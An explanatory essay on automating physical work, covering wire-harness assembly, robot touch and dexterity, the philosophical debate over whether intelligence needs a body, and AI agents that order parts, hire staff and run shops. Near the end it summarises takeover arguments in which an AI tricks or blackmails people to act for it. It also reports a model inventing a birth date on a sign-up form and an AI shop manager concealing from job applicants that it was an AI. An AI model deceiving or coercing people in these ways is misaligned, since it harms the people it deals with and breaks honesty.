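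A wire harness, the branching bundle of wires and connectors that carries power and signals around a car, is still made mostly by hand. *Overview of the State of the Art in the Production Process*, a 2019 review of harness production, found a large amount of manual work and predicted that rising wages would increase the pressure to automate. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*, Ingo Busche, who leads harness design at Audi, puts automation at no more than about 10% in large parts of harness production and assembly. Machines cut the wires, crimp metal terminals onto their ends and push many of the terminals into connectors, but people do most of the final assembly.

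Wires are harder for robots to handle than rigid parts such as steel brackets because they bend. When a robot holds one end of a wire, the other end can be almost anywhere, and it moves whenever the held end does. Nissan and the University of Tennessee have shown a robot repeatedly inserting a 1.6 mm terminal into a 1.8 mm opening, which leaves 0.1 mm on each side. The job gets harder as the connector fills up, because the wires already in place obstruct the gripper.

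Variety adds to the difficulty. One existing Volkswagen connector system has more than 1,000 variants, which can combine into about 200,000 configurations, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Wire harness manufacturing 2026*. Somebody then has to fit the harness into the car. It can be up to seven metres long and arrives tightly packed, so the installer must unfold it inside the car body, according to ARENA2036's *Automated assembly of the Wiring harness in the vehicle*.

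Tests of learned control suggest that much of the difficulty is in perceiving the wire. *WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on inserting plugs, pressing a wire into a clip and laying one in a channel. Software that received exact positions from the simulator inserted an Ethernet-style plug in 96% of attempts. With camera images instead, the same learning method brought the plug within 2 cm of the socket in 52% of attempts and inserted it in only 18%. Similarly, a real arm trained on human demonstrations reached the socket at least 80% of the time but inserted the plug in only 3 of 20 attempts. Adding simulated examples to the training raised that to 16 of 20, mainly because the arm learned to pick up the plug at a better angle.

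The arm in those trials had a force sensor that the software didn't use. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) combined a force sensor in the robot's wrist with one fixed webcam and trained a network on up to 300 demonstrations. The network inserted five types of car connector more than 90% of the time, even when the starting position varied by up to 20 mm. An earlier system of theirs, which followed fixed rules to search for the socket, succeeded 76.7% of the time.

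These success rates don't show how much force sensing helps, because Kernbach and colleagues made the task easier in other ways. The robot started with the plug already in a gripper shaped to fit it, and the trials didn't include locking the plug or checking the electrical contact. In the car-door test, pushing the plug 80% of the way in counted as success. At that point the gripper hit the door and would have needed a new hold to continue, whereas a person on an assembly line would finish the push with a thumb.

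### Brooks on touch

The most prominent case against robot hands catching up soon comes from Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued in 2025 that robots trained on video, or on teleoperation with hardly any sense of touch, are learning from the wrong data. (Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete for some of the same customers.)

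A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force. A video shows how the fingers move but doesn't record what these receptors and sensors detect.

Brooks cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

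Brooks doubts that more data will make up for the missing sense of touch the way more text did for language models. He argues that the earlier successes of machine learning relied on decades of work on recording the right signal. Speech recognition, for example, used ways of processing sound that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks also doubts that a network should learn to turn sensor readings directly into movements, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

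Binder accepts that robot hands are worse than human ones but thinks production can mostly do without better ones. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still pick up and hold things, and some whose loss of feeling is permanent learn to guide their hands by eye. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A factory can avoid the hand by bolting a welding torch or screwdriver to a robot arm.

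The match demonstration gives some support to both. The woman lit the match, and slowness matters less for a cheap machine. At the $3 an hour calculated earlier for a low-cost humanoid, a job that took it four times as long as a person would cost $12 per hour of human work replaced, before repairs and supervision. But the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the force in her muscles. A hook's cable also passes some of the force back to the wearer's shoulder. These examples show that people can manage with much less touch than usual, but they are weaker evidence that a robot could manage with only cameras.

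A reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking. Brooks added that people without arms can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the jobs, and the makers of humanoids promise that no restructuring will be necessary. Binder doesn't rely on that promise and expects factories to restructure a great deal. Binder could therefore be right that production can run without many human hands, even if Brooks is right about humanoids as drop-in replacements for workers.

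Results since the essay have undercut some of its pessimism. Brooks had recommended a list of 15 household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson as a test of humanoid dexterity. Within months, by Binder's account, Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, though nobody has yet done a harder set that Holson posted later. Figure's success with towels and bedding in unfamiliar homes also came largely from the kind of video training that Brooks criticized. However, Holson had already noted that folding towels needs little force or finger sensing and tolerates errors of a centimetre or more, which would be too large for a 1.6 mm terminal.

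Robot hands are improving too. The Sharpa Wave, which is the size of a human hand, has more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, roughly as many as a human fingertip has receptors. It can detect 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. Sharpa remains cautious about general-purpose dexterity, though, and robots still need training data that includes touch. One method that Brooks finds promising, from a group at MIT, attaches a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on the robot's finger joints, while its touch sensors record the contact.

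Some jobs seem to need far less than this. Kernbach and colleagues found that a single force sensor in the wrist was enough for most insertions, but their webcam had a clear view of the socket. A plug behind a panel, where a technician's own hand blocks the view, is a much better test of Brooks's argument, and is the kind of job Binder expects to be automated last.

### Repairs and old buildings

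Many maintenance and installation jobs still need hands. Factory work is repetitive, but a technician may never see the same fault twice in the same place. Finding a fault mostly takes reasoning, which an AGI could do from sensor readings and camera images, but reaching it with a tool can be much harder. Chip plants still depend on people to open the machines and replace worn parts, though they have automated nearly everything else.

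To fix a leaking valve behind a row of pipes, a technician has to squeeze an arm between the pipes, find the bolts by touch and turn a spanner a few degrees at a time. An industrial arm is strong enough but too bulky, while a small humanoid might fit but lack the strength. A person braced against something solid pushes about three times as hard as one standing free. A robot could likewise clamp itself to the pipework or a heavy cart, but it would still have to find the bolts.

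Old buildings make installation difficult for similar reasons. An electrician adding a circuit may have to pull a stiff cable through a conduit with several bends, feeling for the point where it catches. The drawings may be wrong, and previous owners may have put things in the way. The route may include stairs and ladders, which rule out most wheeled robots.

A robot with legs could climb the stairs, but it might not be safe around the people in the building. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its motors use roughly eight times as much energy to keep it upright. When it falls, that energy goes into fast-moving metal legs. This is a problem in a hospital with a broken lift, though not in an empty new factory.

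Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail on a few percent of the tasks, mainly work done by feel, routing floppy things and the most dexterous manipulation. This guess seems plausible. All maintenance and repair is only about 6% of the labour in the breakdown, so even if half of it couldn't be automated, that would be 3% of the total. Such a small share could still stop production if the broken machine were the one that everything else depended on.

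### Designing products for machines

Many of these jobs exist because engineers designed the product for people to assemble and repair. Harness makers have begun to change the design. In the Next2OEM project, Audi and ten partners automated making a wire harness for a car's centre console and installing it. According to Busche, automation rose from about 10% to about 90% in the demonstrator. The designers placed connectors where a gripper could reach them and routed the wires more predictably. A robot arm wrapped the tape and attached the clips (Weber, 2026, *Next2OEM Project Explores Automated Wire Harness Production*). The system also gave the next robot a digital record of each connector's position, so it didn't have to search for the connectors.

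The 90% figure is for one small harness. In the interview *Complete automation requires a revolution*, Busche told the machine maker Komax that automation is hardly possible at the moment for customer-specific harnesses, such as the one that runs through a car's interior. Car makers can make these harnesses easier to automate by splitting them up. BMW's Neue Klasse cars connect each component to a nearby controller, which saves 600 metres of wire and divides the harness into sections. The German standards body DIN (2026) has put design rules for automated harness production into a standard. Busche also notes a financial obstacle, which is that suppliers would have to buy the machinery well before the car maker paid them for any harnesses.

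The same approach works for repairs. Suppose the electronics that control a pump's motor fail. In an ordinary cabinet, a technician has to find the faulty component, reach past other wiring, undo several small screws and fit a replacement. This might take three hours, during which the pump can't run. An engineer could instead put all the electronics in a sealed drawer with a handle, with tapered pins to guide it into place and connectors that join as it slides in. A robot with a simple gripper could then swap the failed drawer for a spare and restart the pump in ten minutes.

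A person or machine still has to mend the old drawer, which may take the full three hours. But the work now happens on a bench, with good light, a fixture to hold the drawer and room for an arm on every side, so a robot no longer needs to feel its way around a cabinet. Aircraft mechanics and data-centre technicians already work like this because downtime is expensive. Builders can do something similar with installation by having a factory assemble and test a complete electrical room, then lowering it into place.

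Replaceable modules have drawbacks. The owner has to keep spares, the extra connectors can fail, and it may be cheaper to scrap a module with one bad part than to repair it. The designer also has to leave enough space to pull the module out. That is easy in a new plant, but in an existing one somebody would first have to remove the old cabinet and rewire the pump, which takes the same skills that the new design was meant to make unnecessary. An owner with thousands of old pumps may find it cheaper to keep paying a technician until the pumps wear out.

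## Whether intelligence itself requires a body

For more than fifty years, some philosophers and roboticists have argued that all intelligence grows out of physical skills that no manual can fully describe, such as a technician's ability to find a bolt by touch behind a row of pipes. If they are right, a machine without a body could never reason well, even about subjects unrelated to physical work.

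The argument began as a reply to early AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and that a computer can do this as well as a brain. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, contrast this view with a rival one from the same period, whose supporters wanted to imitate the brain with networks of simple units. Today's language models descend from those networks, but the classic arguments for embodiment are mostly about symbol manipulation, so not all of them apply to language models.

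### Dreyfus on bodily skill

The most sweeping case is that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, a book from 1972. In outline:

1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognizing patterns, such as words in a stream of sound.
2. People recognize a pattern by expecting a vague whole, and this expectation settles what the details are.
3. Such expectations belong to bodily skills, and nobody can reduce them to rules.
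4. A digital computer can only apply definite rules to definite data.
5. So a digital computer can't be intelligent. A machine could be, but only if it had a body and components sufficiently like ours.

Dreyfus supports the second step with everyday examples. The same haze on an apple looks like dust if you think the apple is wax and like moisture if you think it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets milk tastes neither until they adjust their expectation. For the third step, Dreyfus draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until, at some point, the body takes over. On this account, the driver has acquired something more flexible than rules, rather than memorizing the rules so well that they run unconsciously.

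Dreyfus also discussed particular technologies, so we can check how the argument fared. Speech recognition programs of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns. Dreyfus thought further progress unlikely, because people hear the same sound wave as different vowels or consonants depending on the meaning they expect. The geometry of a flexible robot arm had "so far proved an insurmountable obstacle", and calculating its movements fast enough to play ping-pong looked hopeless. Phones now transcribe speech, and the controller of any six-axis factory arm solves the geometry many times a second.

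Dreyfus was largely right about the rules, though. Speech recognition improved when engineers gave up on handwritten rules and trained networks on examples. Those networks use the surrounding words to identify a sound, which is close to the second step of the argument. Dreyfus was wrong to think that only a body could supply the expectations.

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) gives a later version of the argument, based on relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But it could also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A computer can store millions of such facts, but it also needs a way to pick out the ones that matter today. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed giving it descriptions of typical situations, each with a list of the relevant facts. Dreyfus replied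 that the computer would then need a way to recognize which situation it was in, which raises the same problem again. He thought people avoid this problem because their needs, size and ways of moving shape what matters to them. He concluded that an AI that acted intelligently in our world would need "a model of a body very much like ours", along with our desires and cultural background, and he thought nobody would ever build one.

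This argument doesn't account for text as an easier source of the same information. People's sense of what matters may well depend on their bodies, but it also affects what they write down. A racing column mentions a horse's allergy, but not the colour of the stable door, because the allergy might change the result. A model trained on enough text can learn much of what people find relevant without having their reasons for caring.

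### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more characters, which lead to others, and the learner never finds out what any of them means. A codebreaker might manage it with the help of a first language. Somebody who had no first language could not, and Harnad adds in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. The argument is:

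1. A system of pure symbols manipulates them only by their shape.
2. Defining symbols by other symbols never gives them a meaning of their own.
3. So they have meaning for the system itself only if some of them connect to something that isn't a symbol.

Harnad proposes that words are connected to things through the senses. A network learns which visual features distinguish horses from mules and other things, and attaches the name "horse" to them. It does the same for "stripes". The system can then learn "zebra" from a description alone, as a horse with stripes, and could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. Only a basic set of words needs this direct connection, because the system can learn the rest from descriptions that use those words.

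Philosophers and AI researchers often cite this argument against language models, but it supports less than they suggest. It requires senses, and perhaps a camera would be enough, since Harnad leaves movement out of the argument. He does expect movement to matter too. He also writes that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. If ungrounded symbols gave AI researchers all the performance they wanted, the researchers would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected, though, that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

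It is also unclear whether the argument applies to neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad criticized only symbolic AI. John Searle criticized both symbolic AI and neural networks with a related thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. A network trained only on text seems to be in the position of the learner with all of Chinese literature. A vision-language model is not, because it has learned from pictures which features go with the word "horse", much as Harnad recommended.

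### Brooks's insects and Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks objected to how laboratories built robots. A typical robot built an internal model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, so its plan could be out of date if someone had shifted a chair in the meantime. Brooks's robots had no central model. They kept checking their sensors instead, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". One layer of simple circuits turned the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one to send it to a particular place.

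Brooks combined this method with an argument that higher intelligence must be built on the ability to perceive and move in a changing environment, so researchers should begin with machines like simple animals and work upwards. The method produced good artificial insects. Dreyfus agreed with much of the reasoning but complained that the insects responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing. Brooks then moved on to Cog, a humanoid that was supposed to talk, handle objects and protect itself. By 2007 Cog was in a museum, and according to Dreyfus it had achieved none of its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on Cog, blamed its failure on a shortage of graduate students.

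An early reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argued that the agents didn't have to be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it cost much less. AI agents that write software now support this argument. They run a command, read the error message and try again, so they get plenty of feedback without a motor or a camera.

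The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that in the early 1970s laboratories connected cameras and arms to reasoning programs that solved problems about as well as first-year university students. The resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

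Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and computers can easily beat them. Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take about a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain about ten trillion. An average computer of the time was therefore a million times better than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at chess and a million times worse at perception and movement.

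Moravec's paradox suggests that AI could learn to reason without a body, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI needs one. If reasoning is the easy part, machines could master it long before they can clear a table. Yet Moravec forecast that robots would gain perception and movement first, then learning, then the ability to imagine their actions, and reasoning last, between 2030 and 2040. He expected reasoning programs to keep improving separately, but thought they would need a robot's well-organized picture of its surroundings before they had most human abilities. The paradox has held up much better than the forecast. A single desktop graphics card now performs more than ten trillion operations a second, so if Moravec's estimate is roughly right, something other than computing power is holding robots back. The shortage of recorded movements is a likely cause.

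### Newer arguments for embodiment

In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), researchers at Huawei, call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI. They argue that language models learn from a fixed collection of data and can't revise their beliefs through experience. They think such a model makes things up because it has no stake in whether its statements are true. In their view, only agents that live in a world, act on it and learn from the results can gain real understanding.

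Their main experimental evidence is a 1963 study of kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around a small carousel, and its movements carried a second kitten around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked performed normally on the tests, which measured how well the kittens used sight to guide their bodies, for example when stretching out a paw towards a surface. The study is good evidence that a kitten must move to learn to coordinate its movements, but it provides little evidence about whether a system must move to learn algebra.

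Paolo and colleagues also use "embodied" very broadly, to cover any entity that perceives, influences and learns from its environment. One of their examples is a network router that adapts to traffic. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because these systems learn almost entirely from their interactions with users. A router doesn't act through moving parts, so it has no body in the sense used here. They are really arguing for continual learning through interaction, which a coding agent could do without a robot.

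Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different complaint. In a 2022 essay, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that language models have no stable body or world, so "their knowledge begins and ends with more words" (quoted in Chalmers, 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). LeCun wants AI to learn a general world model so that it could predict the results of its plans before acting.

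LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in

```
16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB = about 115 million MB
```

or roughly 10^14 bytes, which is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison makes text look like a thin source, but bytes are a poor measure of what somebody learns. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and finds out very little. The calculation is also an argument for video rather than for a body. A million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as the child's waking life.

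Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer vision researcher, makes a related case for "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. Li's company, World Labs, builds models that generate scenes a user can move around in. Li wants such models to predict what a scene will look like after an action, which language alone describes poorly. Under both LeCun's argument and Li's, a system could learn without a body if it had data showing how the world responds when something moves.

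In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin gives up most of the case that intelligence requires a body. Constantin had doubted that machine learning would produce real minds, but now expects the industry to build them sooner or later, "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". Constantin still argues that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. Inventing a drug or a machine requires facts about how cells or materials behave, and papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too many of these facts, so somebody has to run experiments. Constantin therefore bets that no drug will enter clinical trials without laboratory tests on cells or molecules, however good the software that designed it, and that a language model trained on existing data will not invent molecular nanotechnology.

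Constantin's argument is much harder to dispute than Dreyfus's, partly because it is a weaker claim. Even a machinist dealing with a vibrating cutter can't learn from reading how stiff a particular clamp is. But the argument doesn't require an AI to do the experiment itself. An AI that sent instructions to a laboratory and read the results would be interacting with the physical world through the technicians.

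### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, argues against the idea that thought requires senses. If thought requires no senses, including the sense of one's own body, it doesn't require a body that perceives and acts.

The argument starts with a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. It resembles the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who hangs in empty space with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. Chalmers imagines an AI that only does arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and eventually proving that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and Chalmers holds that anything conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then looks for such reasons.

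Chalmers concludes that a pure thinker is possible, but allows that a new discovery could change this. The obvious candidate is a discovery that all thinking has some hidden ingredient that depends on the senses or the body. Psychologists have good evidence that some concepts work this way. For example, people probably use visual representations when they think about red. The evidence is much weaker for "two" or "therefore", and it comes from humans, so it can't rule out other ways of thinking.

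Language greatly expands what a thinker can think about. A being that can only read and write could think about Barack Obama or water, because the words reached it through a chain of people, some of whom had seen Obama or drunk water. Most of us know about Julius Caesar in the same way.

Chalmers does not claim that language models think. Showing that a bodiless thinker is possible doesn't show that anyone can build one, or that training on text is a sensible way to try. The performance of real systems is better evidence on both questions.

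### Mathematics and software

AI systems without bodies have now proved famous open conjectures and carry out long software projects, which refutes the claim that high-level reasoning needs a body. Dreyfus asked whether the "higher", logical forms of intelligence are necessarily derived from and guided by "lower" bodily ones. If that were true of each individual thinker, a system that has never moved anything should not be able to produce a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

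New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?* begins with an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity, and suggests that bodies might supply what the models lacked. The evidence soon changed, as reasoning models went on to solve much harder problems without bodies.

Someone who believes in embodiment could reply that the systems borrowed their intelligence from people with bodies, by learning from what those people wrote. The systems' intelligence probably did originate that way. Mathematicians talk about curves, limits and neighbourhoods, and some of their intuition may well come from moving around in space. But anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim that a thinker needs a body. They are claiming only that there must have been bodies somewhere in its history, and every AI trained on human writing meets that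 condition.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Software can check a formal proof and reject a bad step, so a system can practise millions of times without touching anything. Tests do a similar job for programs. Success in these subjects is therefore weaker evidence that AI could do work with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as running a hospital. Success in programming still counts heavily against Dreyfus's worry about relevance, since a programmer on a large project must constantly notice which of thousands of files a change will affect.

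The leading models have learned from images as well as text, so their successes don't show that senses are useless. But Chalmers cites an early comparison that suggests vision adds little to written tasks. OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without vision on law school exams and other standardized tests, and the scores were usually the same or very close.

### Skill in the physical world

Someone who can write a proof may not be able to thread a cable through a conduit. Current models still show this gap between abstract reasoning and physical skill, which Moravec noticed. When GPT-6 Astra wrote machining programs, many of its errors came from parts lying on their sides. Claude Opus 4.7 got a robot's sensors working in minutes but could not get the robot to bring back a beach ball.

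It seems a system can learn quite a lot of the basic physics behind this skill without acting. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. They then showed it pairs of clips in which one was impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On one standard set of clips, the network's predictions were further off for the impossible version 98% of the time, though scores on some harder sets were much lower. Even a network trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Without ever controlling a robot, these networks learned that objects continue to exist when hidden, but they did not learn how to pick one up.

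The two training stages of Meta's next model, V-JEPA 2, help to separate watching from acting. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that showed how the view changed after each command. It could then plan movements for an arm in a laboratory that had supplied none of the recordings, and it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65–80% of the time. The robot recordings made up less than a hundredth of a percent of the training hours, but the model needed them because internet video doesn't include the commands that move an arm.

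Figure's test in 30 homes supports the same conclusion. Videos of people helped the robots a great deal, but only when the robots were also trained on the chores themselves. Neither Figure's test nor Meta's measures how much robot data improves physical reasoning, as distinct from control. To measure that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and ask both the same questions about stacks of boxes or leaking pipes.

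General language models provide a less controlled comparison. The two that lead Playground's index were trained mostly on text and images, and they acquired considerable physical skill. But if AI companies have begun training them for robots, as Playground suspects, the ranking is not evidence that the skill came from text alone.

Part of physical skill is in the body rather than the controller. Cecilia Laschi, who builds soft robots, told New Atlas that a human knee gives slightly on uneven ground, so the leg adjusts without help from the brain. A robot with stiff legs needs software to make the same adjustment. Better bodies could therefore make physical skills easier to learn, and a skill learned on one body may transfer badly to another.

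Physical competence seems to need physical data, but the learner can get that data without a body of its own, from recordings from other robots, videos of people and practice in simulation. Any number of models can learn from the same recordings, whereas a kitten has to learn from its own walking.

### Understanding as people do

The remaining claim is that a system without a body can't understand the world the way people do, however well it performs. Trott argues in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding of language depends crucially on sensory and bodily experience, then a model trained on text alone can't understand language as humans do. This leaves open the possibility that it understands in some other way.

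Chalmers accepts a version of the claim. A being with no senses could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing" either. It could know the mathematics of space but might lack the ordinary idea of space that comes from seeing and moving. Chalmers compares such a being to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room.

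Like Mary, language models can answer many questions about red. Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others that compared how models represent colours and directions internally. A model trained on text arranged them in nearly the same pattern as one that had also learned from images. In such a pattern, orange lies between red and yellow. Chalmers adds that researchers can adapt a text model's representations to control a body with surprisingly little further training.

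Whether an AI without a body can understand the world depends on what "understanding" means. If it means giving the right answers, enough text and pictures may supply it. If it includes knowing what a burn feels like, even a body might not be enough, since a robot with heat sensors could pull its hand away from a stove without feeling anything. The difference matters little for most jobs. A law clerk born without a sense of touch could presumably handle a dispute over sandpaper as well as her colleagues, though she might ask one of them to check how rough it was.

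## How an AI without a body can get physical work done

Businesses often get physical work done by sending instructions to people elsewhere. Architects email drawings to builders, and a purchasing manager can order steel from another continent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that a capable AI could do the same. He considers AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Such AIs could earn money through research and trading, recruit people and operate robots from a distance. He compares a large number of them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet.

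Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in an online supplement to their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* An AI could pay people to help it, trick or blackmail them, or simply ask. They point out that some crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. Both works are about AI that turns against people, but the argument applies equally to an AI doing what its owner wants:

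1. Remote workers get physical work done by sending files, money and instructions.
2. The people and machines at the other end respond to the message and the payment, whoever sent them.
3. So an AI with all of a remote worker's abilities could get the same work done.

The first step is plainly true. The second is true of a CNC mill, which cuts the same part whoever wrote the program, but people and companies often want to know whom they are dealing with and whom they can sue. The conclusion also assumes that the AI has all of a remote worker's abilities, including noticing from far away that a job has gone wrong. (An AI might also gain control of machines without their owners' permission, but none of the methods below requires that.)

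### Ordering parts

An AI that can use a browser can upload a design to an online manufacturer and pay for the part, so most of the difficulty comes before and after the order.

The first difficulty is opening an account. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI systems by having them run real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five online businesses, starting on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. A person can avoid this by taking a few minutes to open the account in advance, much as Andon Labs gave each business a bank account and a debit card. But the account then belongs to that person or company,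 who can close it.

Someone has to check whether the ordered part is right. In the *MUSE* tests, GPT-6 Astra's designs for products with several parts passed every check 58% of the time. If each order had the same independent chance of success, the AI would need 1/0.58, or about 1.7, orders on average. With a lead time of five business days, that would take nearly nine business days plus shipping. Running most of the checks before ordering could shorten this. But the process could also take longer, because it is often hard to tell why a part doesn't fit, and the AI needs someone to measure it.

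Human engineers wait for parts too, but an AI that can design a new version in minutes spends a larger share of its time waiting. If each round of revision takes five business days, ten rounds take ten weeks. Ordering ten versions at once would be faster, but the owner would have to pay for nine unused brackets.

### Hiring people

Many jobs, such as collecting a parcel or painting a wall, can't be ordered through a standard form, so an AI has to find somebody, explain the job, arrange payment and check the result. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills and hourly rates so that AI agents can hire them. It soon advertised hundreds of thousands of people, many times the number of jobs on offer, and some of the early jobs were publicity for AI companies. The sign-ups are decent evidence that people will consider working for an AI, but much weaker evidence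 that AI agents have useful work for them.

AI agents have also hired staff in the ordinary way. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the baristas. Luna, which runs the company's shop in San Francisco, commissioned a muralist and hired two full-time workers. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna did not tell applicants at first that it was an AI, and admitted it only when pressed, for example when an applicant asked it to turn on its camera.

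Fortune (2026) reports that the shop workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so the workers didn't have to trust Luna to pay them. An AI with money but no company behind it would probably find it harder to recruit people, at least for jobs that last more than a few hours.

Luna also has to supervise the shop through security cameras, photographs and messages. When looking at photographs, it has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back because that would leave the shop unattended. These details come from an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Carson calls Luna a decent manager, especially about time off, but says the job is almost like running the shop alongside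 "an AI that has a checklist".

Hiring people leaves an AI more room for error than sending a program to a mill, because a sensible person on site can correct many of its mistakes. But the AI then gets what Carson thinks is reasonable, which may differ from what it asked for.

### AI-run shops

Running a business combines ordering, hiring and selling, and the results show how well current AI does them together:

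| Business | AI model | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shops, from 2025 | Claude | Not stated | Lost money at first, but few loss-making weeks by December 2025 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude | $100,000 | $60,000 left in September |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Gemini | Just over $21,000 | Under $5,000 left in May |
| 15 online businesses, 77 hours, 2026 | Claude, GPT and Gemini | $1,000 each | 12 sales and a total loss of $2,742 |
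| 7 online businesses, 72 hours, 2026 | Seven different models | $300 each | No revenue |

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that a Claude model ran for about a month. Employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. A second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, describes newer models running shops in San Francisco, New York and London, with better stock records and a web browser for comparing suppliers. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the AI to check prices and delivery times before it quoted anything to a customer.

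Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and saved the shop from bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price. Neither AI had noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

At the café, Mona arranged the electricity and internet connections, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Petersson says Mona could consider only a limited amount of text at once, so old orders dropped out of its memory. Luna similarly lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.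 According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules.

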